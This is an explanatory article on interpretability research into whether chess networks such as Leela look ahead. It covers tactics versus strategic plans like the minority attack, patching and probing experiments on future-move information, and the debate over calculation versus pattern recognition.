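# Short-range look-ahead and long-range plans inside chess and Go networks

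## What are tactics, strategy and plans, and what does a game-playing network compute?

Most of today's strong chess and Go programs choose their moves with the help of a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings are adjusted by training over millions of games. Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest chess programs. Its network, Leela for short, takes in a position and returns a probability for every legal move and a forecast of the result. Researchers have found information inside Leela about moves a few turns ahead, mostly in positions with one forced winning line. Does that finding bear on human plans, such as weakening an opponent's pawns or building an attack on the king, or only on short forced sequences, which a player can work out move by move?

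### Tactics and strategy

A tactic is a short forcing sequence of checks, captures and threats. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then goes to h4 with checkmate. The line is three plies long, where a ply is one move by one side. A player can confirm that it works by checking each reply, without relying on judgement. The line of best play for both sides, which chess programmers call the principal variation, is therefore clear.

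Strategy is the pursuit of lasting advantages without a forced line. A strategic move usually makes no threat that the opponent must answer at once, and its benefit builds up over many turns. Strategy tends to depend on features of the position that change slowly, especially, in chess, the positions of the pawns, which can never move backwards.

The distinction between tactics and strategy is not clear-cut. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, say that the chess literature lacks systematic definitions and often confuses strategy with tactical motifs. As a working definition, a plan is a goal several moves away that selects and organises the moves leading to it but leaves their exact order open, though an experiment would need a stricter definition.

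### The minority attack

The minority attack is one of the clearest examples of a strategic plan in chess. In chess notation, a letter from a to h names the file, a number from 1 to 8 names the rank, capital letters stand for the pieces (R for rook, none for a pawn), and x marks a capture. The plan is most typical of the Exchange Variation of the Queen's Gambit Declined. In the move order given in Chess.com's *Minority Attack*, White's pawns go to d4 and c4 and Black's to d5 and e6, each side brings out a knight, and then White takes on d5 with the c-pawn and Black retakes with the e-pawn. Two turns later Black supports d5 with a pawn on c6. The exchange on d5 leaves White without a c-pawn and Black without an e-pawn. The attack gets its name from the queenside (files a to d), where White's a- and b-pawns face Black's a-, b- and c-pawns.

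White pushes the b-pawn to b4 and b5 and takes on c6. Black usually recaptures with the b-pawn, leaving a pawn on c6 that no other black pawn can defend. Players call such a pawn backward, and White's rooks can attack it down the c-file for the rest of the game. If Black takes on b5 instead, the pawn on d5 loses its support. In *The Minority Attack*, the grandmaster Nigel Davies concludes that Black ends up with some pawn weakness either way, though this is less reliable outside the textbook version.

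Exeter Chess Club's *Who's afraid of the Big Bad Minority attack?* explains why White attacks on the queenside, where White has fewer pawns. Advancing the kingside majority would expose White's own king and run into Black's pressure on the e-file. The choice of wing follows from the pawn structure and doesn't depend on the queens, so White can continue the plan into the endgame.

Strong players have carried it out in quite different orders. The first two games below come from Exeter Chess Club, and the third is from *Lesson 12*, a chess lesson hosted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). "Rab1" means the rook on the a-file moves to b1.

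| Game | White's moves in the plan, in order | Number | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans–Opsahl, 1950 | Rab1, b4, a4, Rfc1, b5, axb5, bxc6 | 7 | 11 to 21 |
| Flohr–Apscheneek, 1939 | a3, b4, Rab1, a4, Rec1, b5, axb5, bxc6 | 8 | 14 to 26 |
| Petrosian–Krogius, 1959 | b4, b5, Rfc1, Rc2, Rac1, bxc6 | 6 | 10 to 22 |

Which moves belong to the plan is partly a matter of judgement (one could leave out Flohr's a3 or Petrosian's Rc2). By this count, the plan takes six to eight white moves, or 12 to 16 plies with Black's replies. In practice it took longer because both players made other moves in between, and the capture on c6 came 20 to 24 plies after the first preparatory move. Evans put a rook on b1 before he pushed the b-pawn, and Flohr did so afterwards. Petrosian had a pawn on b5 by turn 11, six turns before Black placed a pawn on c6, and he kept his a-pawn on its starting square throughout.

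According to Exeter Chess Club, Black can open the a-file with ...a5, answer b5 with ...c5 and accept an isolated d-pawn, block with ...b5 and use the c4 square, or attack White's king by way of the e-file and the e4 square. In Donner–Hort (1973) Black blocked with ...b5, so White's b-pawn could not reach that square. Donner still played for a lasting weakness on the queenside, but he changed his moves and brought a knight to c5, a hole that the block had created.

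A weak pawn on c6 does not decide the game either. Evans did not win until turn 81. Flohr also left Black with a weak pawn on c6 but only drew, because the black rook that defended it from the side also took part in an attack on Flohr's king.

That counterattack belongs to the other family of plans, the attack on the king, which Banaee and Lowry also class as a strategy because it develops over several moves. This kind of plan is clearest when the players have castled on opposite sides, because each can then advance pawns against the enemy king without exposing their own. White, for example, can castle queenside and push the h-pawn to h4 and h5 to open a file towards Black's king, while Black does much the same on the other wing, and both players calculate whose attack will arrive first. Such an attack usually ends in tactics, often with a sacrifice, so a program that finds the finishing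 moves has shown only that it can handle tactics. Evidence of a plan would have to come from the quiet moves that opened the file.

Go players make the same distinction but use different terms. They place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete to surround territory. They call local calculation "reading", such as working out whether a group of stones can escape capture and by which moves. Whole-board judgement means deciding which side of the board to build on and which stones to give up to do so. Some sequences that Go players read are dozens of moves long but still tactical because each move forces the next, so length alone does not make a sequence a plan in Go or chess.

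### Policy, value and search

In a network of this type, the policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and the value network predicts the game's outcome. The two can share most of their layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela as a shared stack of 15 layers that feeds two separate output parts.

In a match, the engine chooses moves by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations one path at a time. From the current position, the engine follows moves that the policy rates highly, or that have led to good forecasts so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The value network forecasts the result from there, and the engine adds that forecast to the record of every move on the path. Then it starts again from the current position. The search visits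 good moves more and more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

The same search supplies the training material. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and Leela's developers follow it. The engine plays games against itself with the search switched on. For every position in those games, training pulls the policy towards the search's visit counts and the value towards the final result of the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search spends 480 of 800 visits on b4, 240 on Rab1 and 80 on everything else. The policy's target is then 60%, 30% and 10%. In symbols, training minimises the cross-entropy

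−Σ π(a) log p(a),

where π(a) is move a's share of the visits and p(a) is the probability that the policy gives it. The sum is smallest when the two agree.

The policy learns from a procedure that looks ahead, but must produce its answer without running it. Training reinforces any internal computation that predicts the search's output, whether it follows lines of play or recognises patterns that tend to go with good moves. We can't tell which from the policy's output alone. The value network's target is more distant, since it learns from the result of the game. In Evans–Opsahl, the result comes sixty turns after the exchange on c6, so a feature whose benefits appear slowly can still affect what the network learns.

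Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied the policy network by itself, because when the search is running, a far-sighted move may come entirely from the positions the program examined in its tree, and the network's own contribution is hard to identify. Without search, a position passes through the layers once and the network outputs move probabilities, so any information about possible later moves must arise inside the network. Using that information to choose the present move would be look-ahead in the broad sense. The term "search" is narrower and refers to look-ahead that compares several lines before choosing.

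The network still plays well without search. Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same network there as a bot, with some randomness in its first five moves, and it was rated between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time control. All of these ratings are far above the average player's. In the full engine, however, search can overrule the policy, so a finding about the policy may not hold for how the engine plays.

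### Reading a network from the inside

Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, which researchers call activations. Leela keeps a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares at every layer, so an experimenter can look at c6 or b5 separately. Components called attention heads carry information from one square's set to another's, with a weight for each pair of squares.

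A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether Black has a backward pawn. If it succeeds on positions outside its training data, the activations contain that information in some form. But the network may not use the information, and the probe may be computing the answer from simpler facts, such as where the pawns stand. A common check for the second problem is to train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare the results, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) does.

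Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses the information it carries. Activation patching does this with two positions, an original and a copy altered by, say, removing one piece. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it on the original again with one activation (or all of one square's activations at one layer) replaced by its counterpart from the altered copy. If the probability of the best move drops sharply, the replaced activations held information that the output depended on and that differs between the positions. Patching can't detect information that the positions share. If the missing piece is a rook that gives mate, for example, the test can pick up the mate but will show little about the pawns on the other wing.

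Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher removes one component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and observes how the output changes. The component can be as large as an attention head or as small as the single weight that connects two squares. Ablation doesn't require a second position, but zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal play, and this may cause some of the damage.

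Both methods need a measure of damage, and the chess papers mostly use log-odds. For a move with probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so they are zero at 50%. In one of their patching experiments, Jenner and colleagues measured an average fall of 1.88 in log-odds. A fall of that size multiplies the odds by about 0.15, which takes a move from 50% to about 13%, but from 90% only to about 58%. The change in percentage points therefore depends on the starting probability.

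The look-ahead papers also count moves differently from chess players. Jenner and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "move" they mean a ply, and they count the move about to be played as the first, so their "3rd move" is the player's own second. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports effects up to the "seventh future move", which is the player's own fourth. Seven plies can include only four of the seven white moves in Evans's minority attack, with three black replies in between, whereas seven full turns could include all seven.

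## How was look-ahead found inside a chess network?

Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela, when choosing a move, already holds information about the move it will play on its next turn, and whether that information affects the choice. Including the opponent's reply, the line is three plies long.

A chess network can find many good moves without looking ahead. For instance, a knight fork attacks two pieces at once and often wins one of them, so training could lead a network to favour forks just from their shape on the board. The researchers therefore needed positions where such shortcuts fail. They also needed some idea of where in the network a future move might be represented.

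### Where a future move might be

Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it treats each square of the board the way a language model treats a token (a word or part of a word). The version Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), making it about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

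The last step of the policy network suggested where to look. For every square, the network computes two lists of 768 numbers, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as the target. The score of a move from square s to square t is

score(s, t) = a(s) · b(t),

where a(s) is the "start" list of s, b(t) is the "target" list of t, and the dot means that the network multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The scores of the legal moves then become probabilities. So by the end of the network, everything that decides the score of a knight move to g6 sits on g6 and on the square the knight comes from. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela treats future moves in the same way and keeps information about them on the squares where they start or land. All their experiments rest on this guess. If Leela stored future moves in some other form, spread thinly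 over the whole board for example, the same tests could have missed them.

Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, but activation patching requires altered copies of a position, and it is hard to invent a believable history for each copy. So before they began, the researchers trained Leela a little further until it behaved the same with and without the history, and from then on gave it only the current position. The retrained network was as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games against it.

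### Choosing the puzzles

The positions come from Lichess's public collection of puzzles, which a computer extracted from games between people. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and the collection supplies the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation was at least three plies long.

Ordinary tactical puzzles turned out to be too easy. In an online post about the project, Jenner and colleagues report that early results on them were noisy and the effects often small, probably because simple pattern matching solves many of them. The team then brought in a second network, Little Demon 2, a much weaker relative of Leela with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met all of these conditions:

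| Moves in the principal variation | Network | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the player's own moves | Little Demon 2 | At most 10% |
| Each of the player's own moves | Leela | At least 50% |
| The opponent's first reply | Little Demon 2 | At least 50% |

The 10% limit removes puzzles that a weak network can solve, and most of the 900,000 dropped out at this step. In the remaining positions, Leela does something that Little Demon 2 can't. Leela must also solve the puzzle, because when it goes wrong it may be following some other line, and there are too many wrong lines to know which one to look for. (Even so, Sandmann and colleagues later found traces of the correct line in many puzzles that the network gets wrong.) The last condition keeps only puzzles where the opponent's reply is obvious. If Black had two reasonable replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black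 chose, and there would be no single future move to search for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original number. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601. Jenner and colleagues chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and did not adjust them based on the experimental results. The criteria also do not use Leela's activations, so the filter did not select puzzles for showing the effects the researchers later reported.

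Filtering changed the mix of positions a good deal. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first and second plies land on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. The usual reason is a sacrifice, in which the player puts a piece where the opponent can take it and the opponent does so. A weak network tends to miss such moves, so puzzles that contain them survive the filter. Most lines contain two moves by the player, some contain three, and very few contain more.

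The puzzle with the knight on g6 and the rook mate on h4 is typical. Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. When that pawn takes the knight, it opens the h-file for White's rook, which comes from d4. The first two plies land on g6 and the third on h4. If Leela looks ahead in the way the researchers guessed, h4 should hold information that matters for the knight move, even though the square is still empty.

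### Replacing the activations of one square

The patching test needs a carefully chosen altered copy. If the copy differs from the original in many ways, patching almost anything will change the output. If it differs in an obvious way, such as a black pawn now attacking g6, the test will pick up simple rules about safe and unsafe squares.

Jenner and colleagues automated the choice, again using Little Demon 2. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. It also discarded candidates that clearly improved the player's position, since a queen left where the player can take it changes the best move for a reason unrelated to the original line. From the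 remaining candidates, the program picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king. A piece or pawn on h6 stops a rook on h4 from giving check, so the knight sacrifice fails. A network that evaluates the knight move only by its immediate surroundings would probably change its evaluation very little.

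The researchers then patched each square at each layer, one at a time, and measured how far the log-odds of the winning move fell. In the early layers, h6 mattered most. This was inevitable because the two inputs differ only at h6, and other squares have not yet taken in much information from it. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, as expected, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square.

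In between, h4 was the most important square, which the architecture does not explain. The square is empty in both versions of the position, so any relevant difference in its activations must have come from elsewhere on the board.

The averages over all the puzzles showed the same pattern. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third ply lowered the log-odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88. For comparison, the researchers took the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third plies. Patching these squares lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.55, which takes a move from 50% only to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares was chosen separately for each puzzle.

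The squares of the opponent's reply did not stand out in this way, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much attention, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network does not make the first move look worse. They also don't know why the information is stored mainly on the square where the future move lands and much less on the square where it starts.

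### Following the information between squares

Information that Leela stores on h4 can influence the knight move only if attention heads carry it to the squares the network uses to compute that move's score. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, 360 in all, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights.

The researchers patched the output of one head at a time and found that L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in its table was the one that carries information from the third-ply target square to the first-ply target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

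To check that the connection matters, they set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage. The effect of a single weight is striking because the whole network has about 1.5 million such weights for each position. The timing also fits the patching result, because at about layer 12 the third-ply target square loses its importance and the first-ply target square becomes important instead.

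In the large majority of puzzles, however, removing the connection had an effect of less than 1.5. When Jenner and colleagues looked separately at the 17% of puzzles in which the first two plies land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights did more harm than removing this one. They suggest that L12H12 may have a different function in those positions. Their other results were also weaker on these puzzles but followed the same general pattern. The evidence about L12H12 therefore comes mainly from lines in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

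A player considering a rook move to h4 also has to think about what the rook would do from there. Jenner and colleagues found "piece movement heads" that could help with this. The weights in each head follow how a particular piece moves, so a knight head links squares a knight's move apart. The researchers inspected the tables by eye and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They left out kings, pawns and queens, for which the signs were weaker or harder to study.

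They then cut the links that carry information out of the third-ply target square, but only in the heads that match the piece moving there. If the third ply is a rook move to h4, they would cut every link out of h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4. The network could then still take account of the move itself and would lose only its consequences. The mating puzzle only illustrates the method, because its line ends on h4. The experiment used puzzles whose lines continue after the third ply.

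In 60% of these puzzles the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the links out of the same square in the heads of other pieces had little effect, as did cutting the links out of a random square. This intervention removes well over a thousand weights, compared with one for the intervention on L12H12, but the two controls show that the damage depends on both the square and the type of piece. The function of the heads is less clear. Jenner and colleagues expect them to serve many simpler purposes too, such as tracking what each piece currently attacks, and think that other heads they did not identify probably contribute to look-ahead.

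### Reading the future move with a probe

The interventions show that the third-ply target square matters, but not that the network encodes which square it is. To test for this, the researchers trained a probe modelled on L12H12. An attention head compares the activations of two squares to set how much information one takes from the other. If L12H12 can pick out h4 when attending from g6, a classifier with the same structure should be able to learn to do so.

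The probe starts from the target square of the first ply, t₁, which Leela's own output supplies. It gives every square y on the board a probability of being the target square of the third ply, t₃:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c ].

Here h(y) is the list of 768 activations of square y after a given layer. U and V are learned tables of numbers that each compress 768 activations into 32. The dot product of the two short lists measures how well the squares match, and c is a learned constant. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the example, the probe compares g6 with each square and succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form, with its own U, V and c, takes the third-ply target square and predicts where the piece comes from, here d4.

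Jenner and colleagues trained one probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. This figure is for predicting the target square, although the abstract gives it as the accuracy for the move. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, reached 15%. That is well above the one in 64 expected from blind guessing, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about where the pieces are. The gap between 15% and 92% must come from what Leela learned in training.

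The filter partly explains why the probe's accuracy is as high as 92%. It removed positions in which the opponent has several plausible replies, so each remaining puzzle has one correct follow-up, and Leela itself plays that move when it reaches the position. In ordinary positions, the follow-up depends on the opponent's reply, so no probe could predict it 92% of the time.

In a December 2024 podcast interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked Jenner how solid the evidence from the probe was. Jenner replied that on its own it would be suggestive but very hard to interpret. When the team edited the activations to remove the direction the probe had found, Leela often played worse, but other changes of similar size did about as much harm. They also did not manage to insert a different future move and make Leela prepare for that one instead, which would have been much stronger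 evidence. The probe is therefore the experiment most directly about future moves, but the causal evidence comes from the patching and the ablations, which take more interpretation to connect with look-ahead.

### How the researchers judge the result

In their preprint, Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead and dealt only with the policy network. In the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they called the findings "clear evidence" and added results for the value network. When they repeated the interventions and measured the predicted chance of winning, they saw much the same effects. This was expected and adds little independent support, because the policy and value networks share nearly all of their layers. One more head, L14H3, was important only for the value.

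Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for a broader notion of look-ahead, in which Leela represents moves that it is likely to make soon and uses this in choosing its present move. Leela might start from an attractive future move, such as the mate on h4, and work back to what has to happen first, or it might start from each possible move and check what could follow. The experiments do not distinguish between the two. Some readers doubt that either is happening and suspect that Leela has instead learned to recognise whole combinations as patterns.

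The published experiments follow a single line in each puzzle, so they can't show that Leela compares several lines, as search requires. Jenner described an unpublished attempt to test this, using positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. Leela's evaluation stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. This would be expected if Leela represents that either move is enough to win. But the team had only a handful of positions and no easy way to find more, so they left the experiment out of the paper. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* has since examined alternative lines, as well as the fifth and seventh plies.

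Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) explained part of the missing mechanism in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which examined BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of simple units, only a few of which are active at a time, so a person can often describe what a unit responds to. One unit in layer 8 is active almost only on squares that the player's own bishop can reach, much like the bishop heads in the older network. The researchers also found that the information that decides a move gathers on the move's start and target squares as it passes through the layers.

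Lin and colleagues' main case study is a position with a checkmate in one. BT4 gave the mating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They switched units off and traced this error to units that give too much weight to a defensive task of the pawn on g2. Their method covers the whole network, whereas Jenner and colleagues could identify only some of the heads. But the case study covers only how BT4 evaluates moves on the present board, so how Leela works back from a future move to the present one is still largely unexplained.

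The effects also vary greatly between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that when there is an effect, it is often large, and a tiny intervention can reduce the best move's probability from 50% or 60% to 10%. In other puzzles that passed the same filter, intervening has no effect. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, but Jenner conceded that such after-the-fact explanations should perhaps not convince anyone else.

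The online post by Jenner and colleagues ends with reflections by Jenner alone. He had assumed that finding evidence of look-ahead would go together with understanding how the network works, and was surprised by how easy it was to find the evidence without much of that understanding. He considers the result scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had been motivated partly by the worry that a network might learn a general search procedure with an explicit goal inside it. He thinks it unlikely that Leela contains anything like that, and says the experiments could not even show whether Leela is aiming to win or at something that usually goes along with winning.

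He is also cautious about how much of Leela's play the mechanism accounts for. In reply to a comment, he wrote that the team had the impression that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions than in the puzzles. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. In the interview, he guessed that some look-ahead is always running, but that simpler rules often settle the move anyway, in which case removing the look-ahead changes nothing.

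## How far ahead does the network look, and is it calculating?

Jenner and colleagues' main experiments concern the third ply. Diogo Cruz extended them to the fifth and seventh plies in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using the same retrained copy of Leela. The "seven moves ahead" in its abstract means seven plies, so the furthest effects concern the player's own fourth move, three turns after the current one.

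### Lines of five and seven plies

Jenner and colleagues had found their strongest effects in lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by which plies land on the same square. Each puzzle's label has one digit per ply, which identifies the square where the piece lands, with squares numbered in the order the line reaches them. The puzzle with the knight on g6 is a 112, because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6, while the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three plies land on different squares. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures the piece that made the player's first move, then the piece that made the second, and the player's third move lands on a new square.

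When Cruz patched the target square of the fifth ply, the log-odds of the right first move fell in most types of puzzle. The size of the fall depended on the last three plies of the line:

| Last three plies | Example | Effect of patching the fifth-ply square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
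| The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same at the third ply, where patching does the most damage in 112 puzzles, less in 123 puzzles and the least in 122 puzzles. Finding the same order at both distances would be hard to explain if Leela had learned each combination separately. Cruz concludes that the same mechanisms apply to any part of a line with the right form, whether that part starts now or two plies later.

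The evidence for the seventh ply is much weaker. The order holds only partly, the patching effects are small, and Cruz puts this ply near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Probe accuracy also falls with each later move by the player, and for the seventh ply it is only slightly higher than for probes on a network with random weights.

Long puzzles are also rare, so Cruz relaxed the filter to collect about 2,200 of them. The weak network could now give the right first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious. Leela had to give at least 50% to each of the first three plies, but it did not have to find the player's third and fourth moves. So in some of these puzzles, Leela may favour a different continuation from the one the experiment tests for.

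In lines whose moves land on five different squares, the probe can predict both the player's and the opponent's moves, even though patching the opponent's squares has little effect. But it predicts the opponent's second reply (the fourth ply) less accurately than the player's move that follows. This is odd, because if Leela worked through the line in order, it would need the reply before it could find the move that answers it. Cruz suggests that Leela may encode the opponent's moves less directly, in which case the probe's lower accuracy is weak evidence about the order of the computation.

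Attention heads do different things in different kinds of line. L12H12, which carries information from the third-ply square to the first-ply square, also carries information from the fifth-ply square to both of them in 11223 puzzles. Its effect is much stronger in lines that end in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in lines without a mate. It has little effect in three-ply puzzles, and in five-ply puzzles it mainly carries information from the third ply to the first. No single head has a strong effect in 122 and 123 puzzles, and a few of the longer puzzle types do not fit Cruz's account of L12H12 at all.

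The clearest mechanism for looking past the third ply works best when the player sacrifices material and then checkmates. Quiet moves like those of the minority attack are nearly the opposite of such sequences.

### Two good lines in one position

Jenner's unpublished attempt to test whether Leela compares several lines used only a handful of positions. Cruz searched the full Lichess collection of 4,062,423 puzzles for more and found only 609. In each of these, Leela gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. After either move, it gives the reply, and then the follow-up, a probability of at least 70%. Cruz also required the player's four target squares to be different and excluded lines that ended in mate, because Leela seems to handle those differently.

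With the two lines labelled A and B, patching the target square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This was expected, because that square feeds directly into the score of B's first move. Patching the target square of B's follow-up move, two plies later, often made A's first move more likely too. Leela therefore holds information about both follow-ups at the same time, and each helps support its own first move. The published results use small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

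Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines, but the comparison between them may be very simple. Because the move probabilities add up to one, a move gains whenever a rival loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B each have 45% and all other moves together have 10%. If patching lowers B's raw score by 1, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%, although nothing about line A has changed. The behaviour of L12H12 fits this picture, since it carries information within each line separately and hardly at all between them. (In a few positions with two mates, which Cruz composed by hand, it did link squares from different lines.)

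Evaluating two lines separately and then choosing between them would be search in a minimal sense. An engine's tree search also uses what it finds in one line to decide which line to examine next. Cruz's experiments don't test whether Leela does anything similar.

### Patterns that span several moves

The first commenter on the online post by Jenner and colleagues proposes a different explanation for all of these results. The commenter suspects that Leela recognises patterns spanning several moves without working through the positions in between. For example, a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. A network could learn this as a single pattern, much as it learns the shape of a fork.

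Such a pattern would include a condition about the square where the rook will land. Patching h4 would then break the pattern, and a probe could find h4 in the activations, both as in the experiments. The commenter uses "calculation" to mean a general procedure that makes a move on an internal board, assesses the new position and continues from there. This procedure should also work in positions unlike any in training, whereas a network that relies on patterns must have been trained on many versions of each pattern.

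The commenter later used Leela's value output to test for this difference. If Leela picks the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, it should also predict a win. If it picks the move because the position resembles other positions, the value output could stay low.

The positions came from the German association for chess composition. Composers invent problems to be hard to guess, and the positions often look quite unlike those from real games. The commenter collected 193,704 problems, removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, a conventional engine, which left 54,424. In many of these White wins easily and the difficulty is to find the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. The final set therefore included only the 1,895 problems in which a single first move wins. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves. (Problem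 solvers count only the player's own moves, so a mate in four is seven plies long.)

Leela's policy chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, whereas people and search programs usually find longer mates harder. Its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average prediction fell to almost zero even though Leela had chosen the winning move.

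The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success in puzzles, but conceded that some look-ahead might occasionally contribute. The result on puzzle length is the weaker part of the argument, because short problems may be harder for a reason unrelated to depth. As the commenter points out, a composer with only two moves to work with is likely to make the first one especially surprising.

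Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela. It may often have chosen the right first move because the move looked natural, without calculating why it wins, so a low prediction would not be surprising. His team had used the weak network to filter out such cases. The commenter had considered a similar filter but feared the opposite criticism, that it would select problems that networks of this type are bound to fail.

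Jenner and the commenter ended up with fairly similar views. Jenner was cautious about how much of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he objected to the claim that the test had ruled anything out, since it also used a narrow set of positions. The commenter expected a network that learns a real search procedure to reach a turning point in training, after which it needs much less stored knowledge. Jenner doubted that the boundary is so sharp. He pictured a range from a table that lists the answer for every position to an exhaustive search with no chess knowledge, and placed Leela far from both ends.

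The commenter also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which Black cooperates in getting mated. A general procedure should adapt quickly, because the pieces move the same way and only the opponent's aim changes. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning might not have shown that Leela uses a general procedure.

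The value test can provide evidence against calculation more easily than for it. A low value prediction alongside a correct move suggests that Leela has not established the win. A high prediction would be weak evidence of calculation, because a network could learn that a pattern usually wins in the same way as it learns which move to play in that pattern. The patching results show that information about a future move affects the present one, but this would be true whether Leela calculates or matches patterns. Cruz's finding that the same regularities appear at different distances makes it less likely that Leela stores a large number of unrelated combinations. Leela could still be using reusable patterns, and Cruz writes that the experiments can't determine whether it plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

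Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's late layers sometimes override a correct solution from earlier layers. This complicates tests that count right and wrong answers, because a wrong final move is weak evidence that Leela never found the right one.

### How competing moves develop inside the network

Lin and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by tracing how BT4, the newer Leela network, arrives at a probability for each candidate move. They obtained the simple units that approximate each layer by training substitutes for its parts, because a single activation in BT4 usually takes part in many computations at once. For the part that processes each square separately, the substitute computes

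z = Top-K(Wx + b), output ≈ Dz + d.

Here x is the list of activations that enters the layer, and W, b, D and d are tables of numbers learned in training. Each entry of z is one unit, and the Top-K step keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. A second type of substitute replaces the attention heads and also records which squares each unit draws information from. Three chess players rated each unit from 1 to 5 for how consistently it responded to the same thing. The two types averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's own neurons.

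To trace the pathway behind a move, the researchers removed each active unit in turn and recorded the change in the move's probability. They made a list of the units with the largest effects. They then removed each of these in turn, measured how much the units later on the list changed, and used the results to diagram how the units influence each other.

Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in many positions, using three measures. The first, path overlap, takes the 100 most influential units for each move and divides the number of shared units by the number of distinct units across both sets. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared units per set of 100. It fell to 1.63% (about three units) when BT4 clearly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Randomly chosen sets would overlap by 0.17%.

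The other two measures, path cohesion and path coupling, track how much removing an earlier unit changes a later one. Path cohesion is the average relative change when both units are in the same pathway, and path coupling is the average when there is one unit from each pathway. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group of positions. Where BT4 clearly preferred one move, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%.

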